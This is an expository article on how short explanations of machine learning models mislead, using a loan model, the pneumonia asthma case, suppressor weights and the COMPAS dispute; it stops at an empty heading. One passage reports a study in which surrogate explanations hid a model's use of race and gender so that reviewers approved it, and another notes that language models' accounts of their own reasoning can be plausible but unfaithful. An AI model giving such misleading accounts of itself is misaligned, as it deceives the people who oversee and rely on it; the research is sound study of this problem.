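# Whether short verbal summaries of machine learning models mislead about their reasoning

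## What a one-sentence explanation of a model claims

Machine learning models make predictions using calculations whose details are learned from data rather than written by a programmer. Banks use these models to decide who gets a loan, hospitals use them to estimate which patients are in danger, and chatbots run on them. The calculation may involve a handful of numbers or many billions, and the people who receive the results almost never see it. Instead they get a sentence or two, such as a lender's reason for refusing a loan, a researcher's label for one part of a neural network, or a chatbot's account of how it did a sum. The field that produces and studies such accounts is called explainable AI. A reader can easily take one short sentence as any of several kinds of statement, and whether it is true depends on which kind the reader takes it to be.

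### A loan model with two features

Take an invented lender with a very small model. It has two features (a feature is one input that a model uses): the applicant's yearly income and the applicant's credit card balance, both in thousands of dollars. Each feature has a weight, the number by which the model multiplies it before adding up the score:

score = 2 × income − 5 × card balance

The lender approves anyone who scores 75 or more. The weights of 2 and 5 came from a training procedure, which adjusted them using old loans until high scores went mostly to borrowers who had repaid.

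One applicant earns $35,000 and owes $11,000 on cards. The model computes 70 − 55 = 15, and the lender refuses the loan.

A neural network also multiplies and adds, but it feeds the results into further rounds of multiplying and adding, with a simple non-linear step between rounds. An activation is the list of numbers that represents the network's internal state at one point in this process. The closest equivalent in the loan model is the pair 70 and −55, and it is easy to see what those two numbers stand for. In a large language model, the list contains thousands of numbers, none of them labeled.

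### Three readings of "because of your card balance"

The refusal letter has one line of explanation: "you were refused because of your card balance".

The lender may mean this as a claim about the calculation, that is, about how much the balance added to the score or took off it. Checking the claim requires a reference case, someone to compare the applicant with, since losing 55 points is only remarkable if other people lose fewer. Say the average applicant earns $50,000 and owes $4,000. Researchers call a feature's share of one prediction its attribution. For a model that only multiplies and adds, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the attribution as the weight times the gap between the applicant's value and the average. (Shapley values, a popular and much more general kind of attribution, reduce to this in the simple case.)

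| | Weight | Average applicant | This applicant | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 2 | 50 | 35 | 2 × (35 − 50) = −30 |
| Card balance (thousands) | −5 | 4 | 11 | −5 × (11 − 4) = −35 |
| Score | | 80 | 15 | −65 |

The balance accounts for 35 of the 65 missing points, more than income does. As a claim about the calculation, the letter is true.

Most applicants will instead hear a claim about how the model would respond to a change, that with a lower balance they would have got the loan. That is false, because paying off the whole $11,000 would bring the score to only 70, five points short. Income is the only feature that could have reversed the decision by itself, and the lender left it out of the letter. With an income of $65,000 and the same card debt, the applicant would have scored exactly 75 and got the loan.

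Paying down the card would raise the score in this model, as the letter seems to imply, but another model with the same attribution could respond differently. Suppose the lender takes a flat 55 points off for any balance above $8,000 and keeps the old rate below that. The applicant still scores 15, the average applicant still scores 80, and the attribution to the balance, measured against that average applicant, is still −35. But paying the card down from $11,000 to $9,000 now gains nothing.

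*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on attribution methods with two common properties. The attributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference, and a feature that does not interact with the others must get the attribution it would get on its own. For models about as flexible as an ordinary neural network, a user who relies on such attributions alone can do no better than random guessing at whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. Raising a feature with a positive attribution may therefore lower the score, and the model may still use a feature whose attribution is zero.

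The theorem describes the worst case, and someone who knows more about the particular model can do better. It doesn't apply to linear models, which only multiply inputs by weights and add the results. Still, Bilodeau and colleagues found failures on eight standard datasets. To learn how a model responds to a change, they suggest simply making the change and running the model again, many times if necessary.

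Some readers may also take the letter as a claim about the world, that high card balances make people default. Suppose that people in this lender's town run up their cards mostly after an employer cuts their hours, and that the lost wages later make them miss loan payments. The balance then predicts default without causing it. Training would produce much the same weight whether or not the balance caused default, because it relies only on the two occurring together. In this town, if a relative paid off the applicant's card as a gift, the applicant would not become a safer borrower.

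Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and invented a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, so that they knew the true causes. They then trained a linear model to predict the response. Attributions that reflected only the model's own calculation were worse at recovering the 40 genes than attributions that spread credit to correlated genes, including ones the model did not use. But in a different model, which predicted deaths within five years, the credit-spreading method assigned importance to body mass index, which was not an input. Learning about leukaemia therefore takes different numbers from learning about the model, and "because of gene X" could report either.

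An explanation that correctly describes a model's response can still mislead applicants who act on it, because changing one input in the world may change others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a lender that approves applicants when their salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a $75,000 salary and $25,000 in the bank falls short. If only the salary changed, the model would approve the applicant at $100,000, so an explanation giving that figure would be correct about the model. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 in savings, which is enough for approval because 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. An applicant who took the explanation as advice would aim for a $25,000 raise when $10,000 would be enough.

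Even the right advice may change only the score. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse*, a 2022 paper on this problem, distinguishes acceptance, where the prediction flips, from improvement, where the real outcome changes. The birthday present from the aunt could get some other applicant accepted but would not change the real outcome.

### Faithful and plausible

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes how the model produced its output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often conflate the two properties and that doing so is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

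An explanation can be convincing or faithful without being both. Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, imagine a system that forecasts rain and explains that the god of thunder is angry. Nobody would find this convincing, but if the system does base its forecasts on the god's mood, the explanation is faithful and the system's designer badly needs to know it.

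Even a careful reader can't tell from the wording of an explanation whether it accurately describes the model. Suppose a second lender ignores card balances and refuses everyone from certain postcodes, but its clerk copies the first lender's letter word for word. Only the first lender's letter is true, but applicants can't tell because they can't see either model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. They conclude that human ratings of an explanation's quality measure plausibility and should play no part in measuring faithfulness.

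An explanation can help people make better decisions without accurately describing how the model reasoned. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not explain how the system reached its answers.

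Plausible explanations are also easy to produce, and getting easier. According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), the way developers train language models makes the models' explanations of their own answers plausible by default but doesn't guarantee that they are faithful.

So the check has to involve the model. One method is to build a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the outputs of the original, and explain that instead. But a good imitation can work quite differently inside. Another method, intervention, is to deliberately change an input or an internal state and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies it should. Paying off the applicant's card on paper, in the example above, was an intervention. In a round-trip test, someone rebuilds the described object from the description alone and measures how closely the result matches the original. If the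 description left out something that mattered, the rebuilt version should differ from the original.

None of these is perfect. For language models in particular, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because different tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

### When leaving something out misleads

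Every short explanation omits something, whether or not it is about a machine. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences on how people explain things to each other. People rarely expect a complete cause. They pick one or two causes from a possibly endless number, depending on the question. Miller quotes an old example of a road death for which four explanations can all be right: the physician blames haemorrhage, the barrister a negligent driver, the carriage-builder a faulty brake, and the town planner some tall shrubs at the turning.

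Miller also found that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. In the loan model, the right answer depends on that comparison. Suppose the applicant's sister earns $38,000, owes nothing, and gets her loan with a score of 76. Of the 61 points between them, 55 come from the card balance. A neighbour who owes the same $11,000 as the applicant but earns $65,000 also gets a loan, and the whole difference between their scores comes from income. "Because of your card balance" is therefore a good answer if the applicant asks why the sister got a loan and they didn't, but the wrong answer if they ask the same about the neighbour.

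Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, treats an explanation as a translation from the language of computation into the language of practice, and also as lossy compression, which permanently discards detail. Readers can absorb only so much, so explanations cannot grow as fast as models do, and an explanation of fixed length must leave out more of a larger model. A sentence long enough to state both weights of the loan model would have to omit nearly everything about a model with a billion weights.

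This is right, but the amount a summary leaves out is a poor guide to the harm it does. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) call a model intelligible to the degree that a user can predict how changing a feature will change the output. One of their examples is a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative by adding up weights for thousands of separate words. It is bigger than the model in the loan example, but a user can tell what removing the word "dreadful" would do by looking up one weight and ignoring the rest.

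That suggests a standard for short explanations too, which is that an omission distorts only when it leads the reader to a wrong expectation about the model. Sarkar draws a similar line for scientific models, calling a model incomplete if it lacks some feature of its subject and incorrect if it asserts that the feature is absent. But readers of an explanation often assume that a factor it doesn't mention played no part. If the letter mentions only the card balance, the applicant will assume that income was fine.

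*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) found readers making this mistake. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model for bail decisions that deliberately used race and gender, then made several surrogates that imitated it closely. They showed each of 41 law students either the real model or one surrogate, and asked whether the student would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the real model, 9.1% said they would. One surrogate agreed with the model on 97.3% of cases but did not mention race or gender, and 70% of the students who saw it said they would deploy the model. Another agreed on 98.2% of cases and replaced race and gender with more acceptable features that the model did not use, such as earlier failures to appear in court. Of the students who saw that one, 88% said they would deploy the model.

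Each group had only around ten students, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap is wide. The surrogates could match the model because other features carry much of the same information as race. But a student who read one would expect two defendants who differed only in race to get the same rating, although the model might rate them differently.

Whether a summary misleads depends on what it omits and who reads it, not just on the percentage of the attribution it covers. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examined a credit model whose decisions a language model explains using four features, and found that those four carried 72.3% of the attribution on average. Omitting many features with tiny effects would mislead hardly anyone, but omitting one that could have reversed the decision, like the income in the loan letter, would mislead badly. Subhash, Chen and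 colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, note that a loan applicant needs every listed feature to be one that really changes the output, whereas a scientist looking for leads can tolerate false positives and would rather not miss anything. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, a view close to the argument that explanations of opaque models must be wrong. They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead.

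For the loan model, at least, the lender could give a much better explanation in one line. "At your income we would have refused you even with no card debt" leaves out both weights, the cut-off and the size of the debt, but an applicant who believes it will correctly expect to be refused again if they pay off the card and their income stays the same.

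## A pneumonia model that said asthma lowers the risk of death

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit and which to treat at home. The models estimated each patient's probability of dying, so that hospitals could admit those in most danger. Neural networks did best. On one dataset they scored 0.86, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 means the model ranks every patient who died above every patient who survived. Logistic regression scored 0.77. Like the loan model, it adds up weighted features, and it then converts the total into a probability. The researchers still judged the neural networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

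Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trace that decision to one of the readable if-then rules produced by another program in the project. According to this rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia, so the rule looked like a mistake.

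The researchers asked the doctors about the pattern at the next project meeting. According to a conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors answered that it was probably real. They said patients with asthma who came in with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. Slides by Caruana (2017) add that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. This explanation is very believable, but it is the doctors' judgement, not a finding from the models. The dataset that Caruana and colleagues later reanalysed has 46 features for each patient, and none records the treatment.

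That dataset covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. Caruana and colleagues fitted a generalized additive model to it, which works like the loan model except that each feature has a curve instead of a single weight:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

For each patient, the model takes one number from each curve, adds them up and converts the total into a probability of death. Each extra point in the total multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The researchers also added ten terms that each depend on a pair of features, such as age and cancer. Anyone can look at the curves one at a time. The model scored 0.857, the best of the five methods they compared.

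The asthma pattern was still there. For a patient with asthma, the asthma term is negative. "Asthma lowered this patient's risk score" is therefore true as a claim about the calculation. But most people who read it would infer that asthma protects against dying of pneumonia, which is a claim about the world. Some invented numbers show how far apart the two can be:

| | Died in intensive care | Died with ordinary care | Died overall |
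|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 45 of 900 (5%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 70 of 1,000 (7%) |
| No asthma | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 1,080 of 9,000 (12%) | 1,120 of 10,000 (11.2%) |

In this hospital, asthma makes death more likely with or without intensive care. Patients with asthma die less often overall because 90% of them get intensive care, compared with 10% of patients without asthma. A model that isn't given the type of care can learn only from the overall death rates in the last column. If the hospital used this model to decide whom to send home, it would send home patients with asthma, moving them from the group with a 5% death rate to the group with a 25% death rate.

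In a sense, asthma did save lives here, because it prompted the doctors to act. But that effect lasts only as long as the doctors keep acting on it, and the project wanted a model in order to change whom they admitted. Caruana (2022) similarly argues in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unedited model suits a health insurer but needs repair before anyone bases treatment on it. The insurer wants to know how patients fare under the usual care, and patients with asthma fare well under it.

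### A large weight on an irrelevant feature

Asthma was at least associated with survival in the records, but a feature can have a large weight without being related to the outcome at all.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show this with two sensors that record brain activity. A researcher wants to recover a signal s, which might be 1 when the subject is doing a task and 0 otherwise. The first sensor picks up the signal plus interference d from the heartbeat, so x₁ = s + d. The second picks up only the heartbeat, so x₂ = d. Suppose that the signal and the heartbeat are independent, as in these four readings:

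| Signal s | Heartbeat d | x₁ = s + d | x₂ = d | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The best model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal exactly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the two sensors are weighted equally in size. Yet x₂ alone gives no information about the signal, since it averages 3.5 whether the signal is on or off. It is also uncorrelated with the model's output, because the output equals s, x₂ equals d, and s and d are independent. The model uses x₂ only to remove the heartbeat from x₁.

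It is still true of the model that the second sensor lowers the prediction. If someone typed in a higher x₂ and left x₁ alone, the output would fall by the same amount. This never happens in the subject's body, because a stronger heartbeat raises both readings together and the output doesn't change.

In another example from Haufe and colleagues, one sensor has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition that the researcher wants to detect, and the other has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear combination of the two reaches 0.92, and it gives the second sensor twice as much weight as the first. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue. For linear models, they propose converting the weights into a pattern that shows where the signal appears. When the model has a single output, this means measuring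 how strongly each sensor varies with that output. In both examples the pattern correctly picks out only the first sensor. But the pattern doesn't describe how the model combines the readings, so a researcher who also wants to know that still needs the weights.

More elaborate attributions have the same problem. *cc-Shapley* (2026) computes ordinary Shapley values for a simple simulated diabetes problem. A Shapley value averages a feature's effect on the output over every order in which the features could be added. High values of one feature seem to make diabetes less likely, but the feature is a suppressor, which means it helps the prediction by cancelling something out of another feature. The paper argues that attributions cannot separate suppressors from features that really lower the risk unless the method accounts for what causes what.

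### Units, overlapping features and missing causes

The size of a weight also depends on the units. Suppose a model adds 0.9 points for each extra degree Celsius of fever. If the hospital switches to Fahrenheit, the weight becomes 0.5 and every prediction stays the same. A summary that ranked features by weight would put temperature above a feature with a weight of 0.7 before the switch and below it afterwards. Attributions like the loan applicant's avoid this problem. A temperature 2°C above average is 3.6°F above average, and it contributes 1.8 points in either unit (0.9 × 2 or 0.5 × 3.6).

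When features overlap, several ways of dividing the weight between them may fit the data equally well. If a spreadsheet contains the same column twice, weights of 0.4 and 0, 0.2 and 0.2, or 1.4 and −1.0 on the two copies all produce identical predictions. With the last pair, one copy appears to raise the risk and the other to lower it.

Real features are rarely exact copies, but they can come close. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model that predicts which patients will be back in hospital within 30 days of going home. For one patient, with a predicted probability of 93%, the top four terms were the number of inpatient stays ever (40, adding 0.31 points), in the last twelve months (19, adding 0.30), in the last six months (10, adding 0.28) and in the last three months (4, adding 0.21). "This patient has been in hospital a lot recently" is a fair summary of the four terms together.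 But a stay in the last three months counts towards all four, so the smaller contribution of the last term doesn't show that recent stays matter less than older ones. Caruana and colleagues point out that adding or removing a feature and retraining would change the curves of correlated features.

A cause missing from the data can even reverse the sign of an effect that a model learns. For example, an imaginary company has 100 keen customers and 100 lukewarm ones, and it offers a discount to 20 of the keen customers and 80 of the lukewarm ones. Among the keen, 90% renew with the discount and 85% without it. Among the lukewarm, 40% renew with it and 35% without it, so the discount raises renewals by five percentage points in each group. But overall, 50 of the 100 customers with a discount renew (18 keen and 32 lukewarm), compared with 75 of the 100 without one (68 keen and 7 lukewarm). If the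 company has no record of who was keen, a model trained on its data will predict fewer renewals from customers with discounts.

Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, simulated a more elaborate version. One of them, Scott Lundberg, helped to develop SHAP, a popular tool for computing Shapley values, and the article is part of SHAP's own documentation. They wrote a program that generated 10,000 customers of a subscription service, so they knew what caused each renewal. They then trained a model on eight features and left out two real causes, the customer's need for the product and the number of bugs the customer ran into. SHAP ranked discounts, advertising and bug reports as the three most important features. All three were misleading as guides to action:

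| Feature | Effect on renewal in the model | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | Positive | None (running into bugs has a negative effect) |
| Discount | Negative | Small and positive |
| Advertising spend | Positive | None |
| Health of the economy | Positive | Positive |

Customers who need the product use it more, find and report more bugs, and renew anyway. Discounts mostly go to customers who don't need the product much. The problem with advertising is different, because the data include everything relevant to it. The company advertised more to heavy users and to customers with a recent upgrade, and both groups renew more. The training procedure favours simple models, so the model used advertising as a stand-in for heavy use and recent upgrades, which are the real causes.

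A finance team can ignore this problem when forecasting revenue, because people who report bugs really are more likely to renew. But it matters if the company wants to raise renewals. Adding bugs is obviously a bad way to do that, but spending more on advertising sounds sensible, and the company might discover the mistake only after paying for it.

Dillon and colleagues corrected the advertising result with existing data. They predicted both advertising and renewals from the other features, then checked whether the leftover variation in one was related to the leftover variation in the other. They found no evidence that advertising affected renewals. The same method failed for discounts, where it still estimated a large negative effect, because it can adjust only for causes that someone has measured. In such cases they recommend running an experiment or finding an accident that made the discounts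 partly random.

### The Table 2 fallacy

The model in the simulation also understated the value of sales calls. In the program that generated the customers, each call adds 0.005 to the renewal score directly and another 0.015 by increasing interaction with the customer. It also slightly increases the customer's need for the product. Because the model had a separate feature for interactions, it attributed most of the calls' effect to that feature. A manager who read only the number for sales calls would make too few of them.

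Epidemiologists call this mistake the Table 2 fallacy, because the second table in a medical paper often lists the weights from a statistical model. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, warn that readers take all of these weights to mean the same kind of thing. Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke, using a model that also includes smoking and age. Suppose, with invented numbers, that HIV adds 10 percentage points to a person's risk of stroke, that smoking adds 5 points by itself, and that smoking also raises the chance of catching HIV by 10 percentage points. The table will show 10 for HIV, which is its whole effect, and 5 for smoking, which is only part of its effect. Smoking also causes some HIV infections, which adds another 1 point (10% of 10), for a total of 6.

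If an unmeasured trait, such as a stressful life, leads people to smoke and also causes strokes, then the weight for smoking is wrong even as a partial effect. The weight for HIV is still right, because comparing people who smoke equally removes the influence of stress on it. But the same comparison makes the weight for age wrong if age also leads people to smoke more. An older person who smokes as much as a younger one is then probably less stressed, so the weight for age partly reflects the difference in stress.

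A correct model can therefore give the right answer about the one feature its designers cared about while most of its other weights have no simple causal meaning. *Reflection on modern methods*, a paper on how such models relate to machine learning, concludes that estimating the effect of a different feature generally requires a different model. A sentence that lists a model's "top three factors" takes all three from a single model, so the weights of some may have no simple causal meaning.

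### How often researchers make the mistake

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), Ragodos, Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME, a tool that explains one prediction by fitting a simple surrogate model around it. They found 150 that had used one of the tools to explain a model, 109 of them in top journals. In 42% of the 150, the researchers used the explanations to draw conclusions about the data as well as the model. They typically concluded that a feature has a positive impact on the outcome, or matters more than some other feature. In one paper, the researchers told hotel managers to plan their service around the factors that appeared in the explanations as drivers of guest satisfaction.

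Ragodos and colleagues included in the 42% any claim about how a feature and an outcome go together in the data. Such a claim can be true without either causing the other, so the figure is not quite a count of causal errors. But their experiments suggest that SHAP and LIME are unreliable even for describing these associations. They simulated data with a known, linear relationship, the easiest case. The explanations often got the direction of a feature's effect wrong, even when the features were independent and the model predicted well, and the results got worse as the number of features grew.

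In the loan example, a higher income always raises the score, but the applicant's below-average income had an attribution of −30. Someone who read the minus sign as "income has a negative impact on approval" would wrongly conclude that a higher income lowers the score. Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing each attribution by the feature's distance from its average, which here gives −30 ÷ −15 = 2, the model's weight on income. This improved the results in their tests but didn't fully solve the problem. They recommend that researchers use explanations to form hypotheses and then test them by other means.

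This habit persists despite many warnings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists three kinds of claim found in published papers: that a feature caused a prediction, that raising it by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution, and that it matters more than another feature for the phenomenon itself. No standard attribution method supports any of these claims without strong extra assumptions. The second is false even for the loan model, where the card balance had an attribution of −35 but another $1,000 of debt would lower the score by only 5 points.

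### When a causal reading is justified

The economy feature in the subscription simulation shows that a predictive model can estimate a cause's effect correctly. The feature's value was random and unrelated to anything else about the customer, so its effect could not be mixed up with that of another trait. A randomized experiment creates the same condition deliberately. If the company had assigned discounts by coin toss, keen and lukewarm customers would have received them equally often, and the model could have learned that discounts help.

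Without an experiment, a causal interpretation needs more support. In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Zhao and Hastie (2019) examine the partial dependence plot, a common way to show how a model's predictions change with one feature. To make one, a researcher sets that feature to the same value for everyone in the data, leaves the other features alone, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values. Zhao and Hastie noticed that the plot's formula is identical to one the computer scientist Judea Pearl had derived for estimating causal effects, so under the right conditions the plot shows what would happen if someone really changed the feature.

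The three conditions are demanding. The model must predict well, and none of the other features may be an effect of the chosen one, because holding such a feature fixed would hide part of the chosen feature's effect, as happened with sales calls. The other features must also account for every common cause of the chosen feature and the outcome. Predictive accuracy cannot establish the last two conditions, because they depend on what causes what in the world. Zhao and Hastie point out that a teacher could fit a model that estimates how long students studied from their grades. The model might work well, but adding a few points to a student's grade would not make the student have studied longer.

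Zhao and Hastie tried the method on house prices in 506 areas around Boston, to see what people would pay for cleaner air. It seems reasonable to assume that air pollution does not cause the other features, such as the number of rooms or the distance to the city centre, but it is harder to be sure that those features cover every common cause of pollution and prices. In the plots, pollution seemed to make little difference to prices until it passed a fairly high level, where prices dropped. They left open whether the drop was causal.

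The asthma term would fail this test, because the pneumonia model also includes wheezing, breathing rate and blood oxygen, all of which asthma can affect. Even a correct estimate of asthma's effect would not be enough for a hospital, which needs to know what will happen to a given patient if doctors send them home. That depends on the effect of treatment, and the model has no feature for treatment.

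Some researchers are trying to build causal assumptions into the attributions. *Causal SHAP* (2025) uses an algorithm to infer from the data which features affect which, then adjusts the attributions to match. In tests on artificial data with known causes, its attributions were more accurate. But the standard version of that algorithm assumes that no common causes are missing from the data, and a missing common cause was the problem with the discounts.

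### What the readable rule was good for

Although readers could misunderstand the asthma rule, it probably prevented harm. Caruana and colleagues argue that if the rule-learning program had found the pattern, the neural networks had certainly learned it too, but nobody could see it there. The researchers could have repaired the networks for asthma, for instance by retraining them without those patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't know what else needed repair. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received intensive treatment and survived more often, a network's predictions might lead doctors to send them home.

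The additive model later supported this worry when its curves showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, patterns the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but recommend investigating before changing anything. If they are right, an expert can simply set the condition's term to zero or redraw it so that the condition raises the predicted risk. This is safer than deleting the asthma column and retraining, because the new model could learn part of the same pattern from wheezing and other related features.

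Reading the curves works best when the reader already knows enough to be surprised. The asthma term stood out because the doctors all knew that asthma is dangerous. Readers would probably not have questioned a curve showing that customers renew more often when the company spends more on advertising.

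## The COMPAS risk score: a disputed summary and a three-rule alternative

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a set of scores that estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Courts and jails in the United States use them in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. The company that sells them, Northpointe (now called equivant), calculates them from a questionnaire and criminal records. Each score runs from 1 to 10, and the company labels it low (1–4), medium (5–7) or high (8–10). The pneumonia researchers could argue about the asthma term because they could see it, but Northpointe keeps the exact COMPAS formula secret, so the public argument about COMPAS has relied on summaries by outsiders.

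### The 45 percent figure

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and looked up who was arrested again within two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) fitted a logistic regression to 6,172 of these defendants. The regression predicted whether COMPAS had rated a defendant medium or high, whereas the pneumonia project's logistic regression predicted deaths. ProPublica's regression was therefore a surrogate for COMPAS, built from the features ProPublica had: race, sex, age group, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the defendant went on to reoffend.

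In this regression, being black had a weight of 0.477. ProPublica reported that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, other things being equal. That percentage matches a comparison of two men aged 25 to 45, both charged with a felony, with no prior or later offences. The regression gives the white man a 17.9% chance of a medium or high rating and the black man a 25.9% chance, which is 1.45 times as high. For two men with ten prior offences each, it gives the white man a 76% chance and the black man an 84% chance, so the black man is only 10% more likely to get a medium or high rating.

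ProPublica's news story reported that a statistical test had "isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, age and gender. Some people came away believing that race is one of the inputs to COMPAS. ProPublica never claimed this, and the same story reported that race is not among the 137 COMPAS questions. equivant, the company behind COMPAS, makes the same point in *Continuing the Conversation On Bias*. But the belief has lasted, and *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence*, a 2025 paper, lists race among the factors that COMPAS uses.

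A more careful reader might conclude that COMPAS treats black defendants more harshly through questions that stand in for race, such as whether a parent ever went to prison. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* makes a similar claim, that black defendants had greater odds of a high score and that the other factors could not explain the gap.

### What the age groups hid

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) object that a surrogate can give race a large weight even if the original score ignores race. Discounts got a misleading weight in the subscription example for a similar reason. Suppose a score is 60 minus the defendant's age, and the surrogate uses only each person's race and age group. A black defendant aged 27 and a white defendant aged 33 are both in the 25-to-45 group, but they score 33 and 27. If these two are typical,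 the surrogate will add 6 points for being black, because race is the only input that differs between them. According to a 2018 draft of the same article, 27 and 33 were the median ages of black and white defendants in the Broward data.

How much this matters depends on how COMPAS handles age. The company's guide for practitioners gives a formula for the violent-crime score, which amounts to this:

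score = −a × age − b × (age at first arrest) + c × (past violence) + d × (work and education) + e × (past noncompliance)

The letters a to e stand for weights that the company does not disclose. If the formula is right, every extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. Rudin and colleagues checked this by looking at the lowest score at each age. These scores should belong to people with no criminal record before the current arrest, because nothing else raises their score. Under the formula, the lowest scores should form a straight line when plotted against age.

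Both COMPAS scores fall with age, but more slowly at older ages. In the score for crime in general, each extra year takes off about 0.056 points up to age 33, then 0.033 points up to about 50, and 0.021 after that. These are points on the raw score, before the company converts it to a scale of 1 to 10. The violent-crime score drops by 0.205 points a year until about 22 and by 0.070 a year after that. A rule that uses three broad age groups leaves out most of this variation.

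Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from every score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race to a random forest, which averages many decision trees, reduced the typical error on the general score only from 0.533 to 0.524. They conclude that, given age and criminal history, COMPAS depends at most weakly on race.

Their criticism of the regression is more convincing than this conclusion. Adding race made the predictions slightly better with all four methods they tried. Criminal history poorly predicted the part of the scores that age didn't explain, so most of what goes into the scores besides age is still unknown. They also lacked the answers to the 22 questions about work, education and drug use, which could well be related to race. They acknowledge that only the company could confirm their reconstruction. The reanalysis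 therefore doesn't rule out that COMPAS depends on race or on stand-ins for it, although ProPublica's regression doesn't show that it does.

Rudin and colleagues also made a mistake in their 2018 draft, where they wrote that ProPublica had assumed a linear effect of age. They corrected this to three age groups in the published version. Readers could have caught the error because ProPublica had published its regression.

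The company replied that the formula in its guide was "clearly informal" and that the guide was not the place to discuss how the company transforms variables. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues ask how an equation can be informal. The formula is a short summary of a model. A probation officer could correctly learn from it that older people score lower, but would get the wrong answer if they used it to calculate how much one more year of age changes a score.

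Even the number of inputs is disputed. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* puts it at six and says most of the 137 questions measure a person's needs, which play no part in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 questions behind the violent-crime score. Much of the difference probably comes from whether one counts individual questions or the subtotals the company makes from them. Defendants cannot see the variables or the scoring process, although the company points out that every agency using COMPAS can.

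### Unequal errors

Whether COMPAS uses race is a different question from whether its errors are fair. ProPublica also compared the ratings with what defendants later did:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated medium or high, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated medium or high | 63% | 59% |

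These percentages come from simple counts, so the objection about age groups does not affect them. But they don't show that COMPAS uses race either. Rudin and colleagues tried a rule that predicts a new arrest for all defendants aged 24 or under and no others. Among people who were not arrested again, the rule wrongly flagged black defendants about ten percentage points more often than white defendants, although it uses only age. The gap for COMPAS is about 21 points.

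Northpointe's defence relies on the last row of the table, where a medium or high rating means roughly the same thing for both groups. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder to ProPublica, also concludes that the reporters failed to show bias. Both sides' numbers can be correct. In these data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. If a high rating means the same for both groups, the group with more new arrests will get more high ratings, and usually more of its members who are not arrested again will be rated high. Deciding which of these quantities should be equal is a moral question that knowing the full COMPAS formula would not settle.

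### How a close imitation can name the wrong features

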